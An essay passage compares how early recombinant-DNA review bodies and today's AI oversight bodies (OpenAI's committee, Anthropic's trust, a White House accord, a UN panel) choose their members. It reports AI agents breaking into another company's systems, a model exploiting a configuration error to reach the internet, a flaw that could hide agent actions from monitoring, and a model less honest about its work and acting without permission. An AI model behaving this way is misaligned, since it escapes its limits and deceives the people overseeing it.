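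The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board worked from August until 21 December 1976. It could hire consultants and request documents from the two universities. Its members heard from scientists on both sides and listened to them debate each other, much as a jury would. Scheffler reports that the board called itself a citizens' court and wanted proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the work was safe for the city. It can't have applied that standard literally, because according to *One city's concern*, a press report of the time, it let the research go ahead on conditions despite concluding that neither the risks nor the benefits were properly known.

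The board accepted P3 work under the NIH guidelines and added rules of its own:

- Every P3 experiment had to use bacteria that NIH had certified as very unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, a level of biological containment known as EK2.
- Laboratories had to write a safety manual, train all their staff, and test their bacteria for purity and resistance to antibiotics.
- They had to try to detect whether bacteria were surviving in workers' intestines, and report any unusual illness to the city.
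- Each institution's safety committee had to include a technician and a member of the community.

In January the council extended the moratorium by 30 days, not the 90 Vellucci wanted. In February it rejected his proposal for a complete ban and then adopted the board's rules by nine votes to none. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) also created a city biohazards committee, banned experiments that needed stricter containment than P3 with EK2, and set a fine of $200 a day. It applied to every laboratory in the city, whereas the federal guidelines didn't bind companies working without federal money.

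### Knowing the science

The scientists at Asilomar were highly able. James Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg already had Nobel prizes, and several other participants later won them. But most were experts in molecular biology, and the question was whether altered bacteria would make people ill. Anderson, who later called the participants "innocents abroad", asked the members of one working group to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted to having too little experience.

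This gap mattered because much of the danger depended on whether K-12, the strain of *E. coli* used in most laboratories, could become able to cause a serious gut infection. The group working on bacteria had calculated how unlikely this was, but the debate moved too fast for most participants to absorb the point. Experts did not dismiss the danger until another meeting in 1977. Selecting participants by an examination in molecular biology would not have revealed the problem, because nearly everyone at Asilomar would have passed.

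Ability did not produce unanimity either, as the 2011 LessWrong author would have expected. Watson signed the call for a moratorium in 1974 but demanded its end at Asilomar, where he and Lederberg voted against the final statement.

Cambridge's members knew far less, but they learned enough to impress scientists on both sides of the dispute. According to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*, an article in Harvard's student newspaper, George Wald, a biologist who opposed the research, praised the board's "sober judgement" although it had decided against him. Matthew Meselson, a biochemist who supported the research, was also impressed. His one reservation was that the rules required EK2 for all P3 work, a combination he thought would be safe enough for P4 experiments.

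Daniel Hayes, the former mayor who chaired the board by then, explained that members feared NIH might later move some P4 experiments down to P3, so they added a precaution in advance. That is quite a sophisticated worry for a lay panel, but the precaution came from a University of Michigan study. The board was choosing among safeguards that scientists had invented. That is much easier than inventing a safeguard such as a safer virus, which no group of eight residents would have designed overnight.

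### Questions left out

The Asilomar organisers kept the agenda narrow because they had less than four days and an audience that knew little about weapons policy or ethics. But their choice of participants made it hard to notice how narrow the agenda was. The French biologist Philippe Kourilsky, who attended, thought the meeting lacked ecologists with a global view, and the lawyers spoke too late to change much.

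The Cambridge board's scope was narrow too. Sullivan had asked it about P3 research and public health, and in its report the board treated the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering as outside its remit. But it considered everyday matters that had received little attention at Asilomar, such as what happens to a technician who falls ill and who would notice if a laboratory broke the rules. It also argued that scientists should not be the only people to weigh the risks and benefits.

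The value of local knowledge became clearer in 1980, when the biotechnology company Biogen wanted to open a laboratory in the city. The board met again and found that many nearby buildings used wooden sewers that were over a century old and leaked into basements. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste before it reached the drains. Two years later, one of its technicians mistakenly poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink.

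### Who had something to gain

Nearly all the scientists at Asilomar stood to gain or lose from the rules. Those in each speciality feared that scientists from another would restrict their work. According to the journalist John Lear, whom Fredrickson cites, Cohen had threatened to write his own letter in 1974 because he thought Berg's group might single out his field, and Berg then invited him to sign the group's letter. Some of the stakes were financial. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen's technique three months before the conference, and *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how the prospect of gene cloning raised commercial questions as well as fears about safety.

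The scientists had stopped their own experiments before anyone forced them to, and some accepted containment requirements that they could meet only in scarce, expensive laboratories, so these interests didn't simply push them towards permissive rules. But the voluntary pause also helped them keep control of regulation, which means it doesn't prove they were disinterested.

The Cambridge report stressed that its members were independent and had no "empathy factor", meaning that they didn't worry about universities losing grants or researchers. That removed one bias but may have added another, because residents would bear the risk of an accident while most of the benefits went elsewhere. Sullivan also didn't entirely avoid people with prior sympathies. Scheffler describes one member, the Tufts University scholar Sheldon Krimsky, as aligned with Science for the People. Sullivan picked every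 member himself, so Cambridge was lucky that he seems to have wanted an honest answer.

### Winning acceptance

Journalists praised Asilomar, but the public argument grew worse after it. Opponents went to court, members of Congress drafted bills, and towns held angry meetings. The scientists had settled the matter among themselves, and other people had no particular reason to accept their decision. Congress never imposed its own rules, so the scientists' approach survived nationally.

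The Cambridge council, which had split 5–4 over the moratorium, voted unanimously for the board's rules, although Vellucci filed a statement recording his opposition. The scientists were less content. Baltimore complained to MIT that the city now forbade work that NIH allowed, and some Harvard biologists had to borrow space in other laboratories. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* records one councillor's admission that a ban would only have driven researchers to work "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town.

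Acceptance didn't automatically extend to later projects. When Biogen arrived, a former board member said her neighbours were very frightened. But Biogen preferred Cambridge to neighbouring towns, partly because it thought the dispute there was settled. In Somerville, which had no rules, about 200 residents came to question another company's plans, and the company gave up on the site. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had passed their own rules, and the area had the world's densest cluster of biotechnology firms. Scheffler argues that predictable local rules helped the industry grow. They may have, but companies also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and the promise of jobs and taxes had softened even Vellucci's opposition by 1982.

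### Fifty years later

Botelho (2019) notes in *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era* that critics have long attacked Asilomar as insular. Watson, by contrast, came to regret supporting the moratorium and campaigned against any law on the research, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*.

Another reassessment, *A Controversy On Tape*, describes how Asilomar came to symbolize self-regulation and secrecy, and Cambridge participation and openness. That contrast is too simple, since Asilomar admitted 21 journalists and kept tapes of the sessions, while a single official handpicked the Cambridge board.

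None of the feared disasters happened. NIH began to relax the rules substantially at the end of 1978, and in hindsight both bodies were more cautious than necessary, Cambridge slightly more so. But we can infer little from that about how well they judged the evidence they had. Fredrickson argues that judging Asilomar fairly means ignoring both the absence of accidents and the later benefits.

A harmless outcome is also poor evidence of good judgement. Suppose a careful body would approve research with a 1% chance of disaster, and a careless one would approve research with a 10% chance. An observer starts out thinking a body is equally likely to be either. If it approves the research and no disaster follows, the chance that it was careful rises only from 50% to about 52%.

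The comparison is also weak because Asilomar had to devise rules for a whole field, while the Cambridge board had four months to review existing rules for one city and could draw on the scientists' work. The board's success therefore can't show that laypeople could have replaced the experts.

The case does count against the 2011 author's prediction that the public would reject a frightening technology even after a thorough explanation. Eight people, most without scientific training, listened to a mayor who wanted a ban and to experts who disagreed, and chose to let the work continue. They were handpicked, so a group chosen by lot might have decided differently. A fairer test would give experts and laypeople the same safety files at the same time, including some on systems that really were dangerous.

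## How bodies that decide or advise on AI choose their members

One official picked the whole review board in Cambridge. Small groups also pick most members of the bodies that now oversee advanced AI, though these bodies differ widely in their powers. They can be compared by asking who chose the members, what evidence of judgement the choice was based on, which decisions the members make, who can remove them, and whom their decisions bind.

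### OpenAI's board and its safety committee

OpenAI began as a charity, and in 2023 the charity's board still controlled the company. On 17 November, four of its six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal power to do this, but they needed employees to run the company, and more than 700 of roughly 770 threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

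In March 2024, a law firm hired to review the episode reported that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. He rejoined the board that month. Two of the departed directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, argued in *The Economist* in May that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

The same month, the new board created a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations to the full board, with Altman as one of its four leaders (OpenAI, 2024). Fortune (2024) expected his role to attract scrutiny. Four months later, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the company turned the committee into an independent oversight body chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning.

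OpenAI reorganised again in October 2025. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, the company that builds and sells the models, and can appoint and remove its directors. In a memorandum with California's attorney general, OpenAI agreed that the safety committee of the foundation's board could halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds permitted it. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI nomina Paul Christiano nel comitato sicurezza modelli* describes the committee as able to approve or reject new models. The foundation's board chooses its members by co-optation, meaning that its directors fill their own vacancies.

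Their most recent choice for the committee, in September 2026, was Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021 and later evaluated models for the US government. The foundation cites that experience, his technical judgement, and its wish for people who will challenge prevailing assumptions. He seems likely to do so, which suggests that the board wanted more than agreement. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, says that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. However, he will be a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group, and he keeps an advisory post in government, where he will have to stay out of anything involving OpenAI.

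Christiano is also one of the few people in such posts to give numbers. He puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but warns that these are subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise model. The figures imply an average risk of nearly 6% a year in the second and third years, so he expects the danger to grow.

Outsiders can already check one of Christiano's earlier forecasts. In a public exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2022, he gave about an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. Christiano's estimate was almost the same as the specialists' average in the forecasting tournament described earlier, so it isn't a sign of unusually poor judgement. But the foundation could have tested candidates by collecting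 twenty such forecasts from each, and there is no sign that it did.

### Who decided to stop in 2026

OpenAI's recent pauses in training should show who uses these powers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

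Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities were outpacing safety work. Anthropic reached a different conclusion about its own models, saying it wouldn't need to pause the most capable ones if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Each company made its own decision without needing an outside body to agree.

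On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classed the Astra model as the company's first with critical cybersecurity capabilities, but judged the safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI had restarted its largest run four days earlier.

Later that month a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and repaired the weaknesses they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

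Outsiders played a part in OpenAI's restart of frontier AI training but didn't control it. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators had not verified those fixes as of 22 October.

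OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told NPR that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, a Greek account of the *Wall Street Journal*'s report, attributes the decision to the model being less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to act without permission, though it was better at finishing demanding tasks without help. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and having it give up lazily at the first obstacle. Deciding how much overstepping to tolerate for better work is partly a value judgment, not just a factual question of how often the model oversteps, and a company employee explained OpenAI's answer.

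Under OpenAI's written rules, a group of staff advises on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, company leaders decide what to do, and the board's safety committee oversees them. In its long posts of August and September, OpenAI doesn't name any board or committee as having made a decision. According to the August post, staff on the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

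Management most likely decided on the pauses. The committee may have approved them or pressed for them privately, but outsiders can't tell, so they can't use the episode as evidence of its members' judgement. The pauses also didn't test the committee's power, because it had no reason to overrule managers who had already stopped. We would learn much more from a case in which the managers wanted to release a model and the committee refused. Even then, the events of 2023 suggest that the outcome could depend on how staff and investors responded.

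### Anthropic's trust

In *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)*, published two weeks after Altman's dismissal, Kantrowitz (2023) asked whether people could trust Anthropic's rather different structure. Anthropic had given the Long-Term Benefit Trust a special class of shares, Class T, which let the trustees elect and remove some of the company's directors. Anthropic says trust-appointed directors became a majority when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

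Anthropic justifies the trust by saying that people with no financial interest in the company can balance the public's interests against those of its stockholders. It describes five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic says existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, so this is another case of co-optation, in which the company being overseen has a say.

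By late October 2026, the named trustees were:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, who chairs the trust
- Richard Fontaine, a national security expert
- Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank
- Christopher Stubbs, a physicist and former dean of science at Harvard, whose appointment CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports

Anthropic had said in July that it planned to fill a fifth place.

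Anthropic's stated reasons for these choices mostly concern experience. It quotes Shah on what Fontaine's background in national security adds. In Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, says that Bernanke's judgement will help the company anticipate AI's effects on economies and workers. She used similar language about a new director, Chris Liddell, who Anthropic says has the "judgement and experience" it looks for in board members. None of these announcements mentions a test.

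In March 2007, Bernanke said the damage from risky American mortgages seemed likely to be contained, which was badly wrong. Many economists admire how he then handled the crisis, and he later won a Nobel prize for research on banks. A selector can learn more from that error and his response to the crisis than from his job title. But both concern finance, and nobody on the trust has a comparable public record of decisions about AI releases.

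The trustees are financially independent of Anthropic, but they can still have ties to it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, became a trustee in January 2026 and left later that year for a job at the company, according to Anthropic. Nothing suggests he had gone easy on Anthropic as a trustee. But the other trustees now know that serving can lead to a job there, and the trust has no obvious way to show that this never affects them.

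Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust served one-year terms, and that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It defended this power as a safeguard for an experimental arrangement, and said the required majorities would rise as the trust gained power. In 2024 the LessWrong writer Zach Stein-Perlman objected that outsiders couldn't know whether the trust had any real power as long as the company kept the thresholds secret.

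Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing, published in late October 2026, gives more detail on control of the company. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust can't directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but it could replace enough directors to get a board that would. That may be enough to settle who runs the company, but it's a slow way to stop an imminent release. OpenAI's committee has a more useful power for that purpose, at least formally.

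The filing also gives Anthropic's seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the company calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and wants to protect its leaders from market forces. The same article raises the objection that ordinary investors lose influence, and that some visionary chief executives have regretted ignoring their investors.

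The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that, because the trust controls the board, stock exchange rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee. The company is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, on the committee. A trust meant to keep insiders in check has therefore made it possible for an insider to help nominate directors. The trust still elects the majority of the board, though, and could presumably refuse a nominee it disliked.

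### The White House accord

Since 29 September 2026, six American technology companies have promised to have an oversight committee of some kind. Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that day with leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whom Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists. Companies agree to four layers of oversight:

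1. controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the others and makes sure that problems get fixed

The accord passages in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) require the auditor and the committee to be independent but set no standard of competence for either. Each company designates its own committee. According to Kumari's *US AI accord*, the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method.

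A company that chooses its own auditor can shop around for a favourable report. Suppose a model is unsafe and each of five auditors, judging independently, has a 20% chance of passing it. A company that hires one at random has a 20% chance of a favourable report, but this rises to 67% if it can consult all five in private and publish the report it likes best.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the commitments a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in each company's technology. They may well help a company that has no such controls. The accord is not currently legally binding, though the signatories accept that governments might later turn the commitments into law. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump described the approach as "self-policing".

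On 4 October, Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, will lead it and that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent will be members. All three already held high office, and knowledge of AI doesn't seem to have been a condition of membership. Unlike the company committees, the force answers to an elected president. It is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027.

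### The UN's scientific panel

The United Nations ran the most open competition of any of these bodies. More than 2,600 people answered an open call for the 40 seats on its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Three UN bodies, responsible for telecommunications, digital technology, and education and science, reviewed the applicants. Secretary-General António Guterres then proposed 40 members, and the General Assembly appointed them for three years (United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*). The United States voted against the appointments.

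The resolution that founded the UN's AI scientific panel called for outstanding expertise, a range of disciplines, and balance between regions and between men and women. It allowed at most two members of the same nationality or from the same institution, and required members to disclose conflicts of interest. Capital FM's *UN chief submits list of individuals for AI scientific panel* (2026) reports that members serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government, company or institution.

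About 1.5% of applicants got a place on the panel. How much this selection improved the panel's judgement depends on what the reviewers looked at. If their ratings predicted judgement no better than years of experience predict job performance (a validity of 0.07), members would have judgement about 0.18 SD better than the average applicant's. If the ratings predicted it as well as work sample tests predict job performance (0.33), the gain would be about 0.83 SD. The stated criteria concern knowledge and background, so the gain may be closer to the lower figure, although applicants to a panel like this were probably an able group already.

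The panel can't forbid or approve anything. Guterres told its first meeting that its work was scientific, unlike that of the policy-oriented body that had recommended creating it (United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, and a fuller one is expected in 2027 (Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*). One of the preliminary report's main warnings is that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it, which is a problem for a panel that can only supply evidence (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

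The UN's AI panel deliberately combines scientific review with diplomatic appointment. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations and written by a former negotiator for developing countries, argues that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. Having diplomats approve the list of 40 members can help keep the assessments politically realistic, but it can also weaken the scientists' independence.

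Influence can also come from donors. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports close links between the UN's AI panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These links don't prove that anyone slanted the findings, and the panel's co-chairs have made statements unfavorable to the industry. Yoshua Bengio said science can't currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, and the journalist Maria Ressa said the forces driving AI aren't the ones that will deliver its benefits. But the field is small and a few donors fund much of it, so disclosure rules will keep revealing conflicts and won't increase the number of experts who are free of them.

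### Asking the public

Several organisations have asked ordinary people about AI instead, usually for advice.

In 2019, British researchers and the data protection regulator ran two citizens' juries of 18 people each, chosen to represent the public. Over five days, they considered when an AI's decisions should be explainable, even if that made the AI less accurate. Jurors mostly preferred accuracy for medical uses, such as diagnosing strokes, but cared more about explanations in hiring and criminal justice. The regulator drew on their views when it wrote guidance for companies, although it was not required to.

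Later exercises, whose members were also drawn by lot, varied greatly in size. A People's Panel of 11 people followed the events around Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023 and made recommendations. In 2024, a Belgian government project brought together 60 people for three weekends to advise on European AI policy. No government had to act on either group's proposals. The smaller panel was more likely to leave out minority groups. In a simple lottery, a group that makes up 10% of the population has a 31% chance of having no members on a panel of 11, but only a 0.2% chance on a panel of 60. A balanced draw would reduce that risk.

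A deliberative poll is better for measuring whether people change their minds. Organisers survey a sample, give its members balanced briefing papers, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey. Meta and Stanford University held one on AI chatbots in 2023, with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Afterwards, majorities said they would accept chatbots that behave like humans or remember past conversations, as long as users know about it. Meta chose the topic and kept the right to ignore the answers. The poll was about how chatbots should behave, so it is also weak evidence of how the same people would decide whether to release a dangerous model.

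In 2023 Anthropic trained a model on principles drawn from a public vote. Its staff had written the list of principles, or constitution, that guided its models, and the company acknowledged that this gave developers an outsized role in choosing an AI's values. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, it recruited about 1,000 Americans, roughly representative by age, sex, income and region. They proposed 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast more than 38,000 votes on them. The organisers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, and turned the popular ones into a public constitution.

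About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on meeting the needs of people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution. The two models were about equally capable and helpful, but the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias. The participants had voted individually and online without discussing the statements, so the project couldn't show whether discussion would have changed their views.

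The public's model remained an experiment. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from the project to the constitution for Claude, its commercial AI. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people around the world and changed parts of its rules for model behaviour in response. Both companies decided which suggestions to accept. Critics such as the sociologist Mona Sloane call it "participation-washing" when an organisation consults people to look accountable but gives them no power. The charge seems too harsh here, since both exercises changed the companies' rules, though neither company offered the public a vote on what to build or release.

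### The bodies compared

| Body | Who chose the members | Evidence of judgement | Decisions | Who can remove them | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety committee | The foundation's directors | Careers and reputation | Oversees safety and can halt a release | The foundation's directors | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's trust | Existing trustees, consulting the company | Careers and reputation | Elects and removes most directors | Terms of one year in the 2023 design; stockholders could change the trust | Anthropic, through its board |
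| Board committees under the accord | Each company | None specified beyond independence | Oversee controls and audits | Each company's board | Only companies that choose to comply |
| Super Intelligence Force | The president | High office | Coordinates federal policy and reports | The president | Federal policy, through the president |
| UN panel | Guterres, after a review, then the General Assembly | Expertise shown in applications | Assesses evidence | Terms end after three years | Nobody |
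| Belgian citizens' panel | A lottery | None | Made recommendations | Ended with its report | Nobody |
| Anthropic's public input, 2023 | Organisers, by demographic quotas | None | Proposed and voted on principles | Ended with the vote | Nobody |

Nobody appears to have tested candidates for any of these bodies by asking them to judge an invented safety file or make forecasts. That's understandable, because a former central banker might refuse to sit an exam, and selectors can learn a good deal from a long career. But the selectors haven't published how they weighed those careers, so rejected candidates and the public can't check their choices.

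Selection was also most open where the members had least power. More than 2,600 people could compete to write reports that no company has to follow, while a few insiders chose the people who have power over OpenAI and Anthropic. Those insiders sometimes choose the same people. Christiano was one of Anthropic's five original trustees before he joined OpenAI's committee. Both companies may have recognised his good judgement, but the overlap also makes their oversight bodies less independent of each other than they look.
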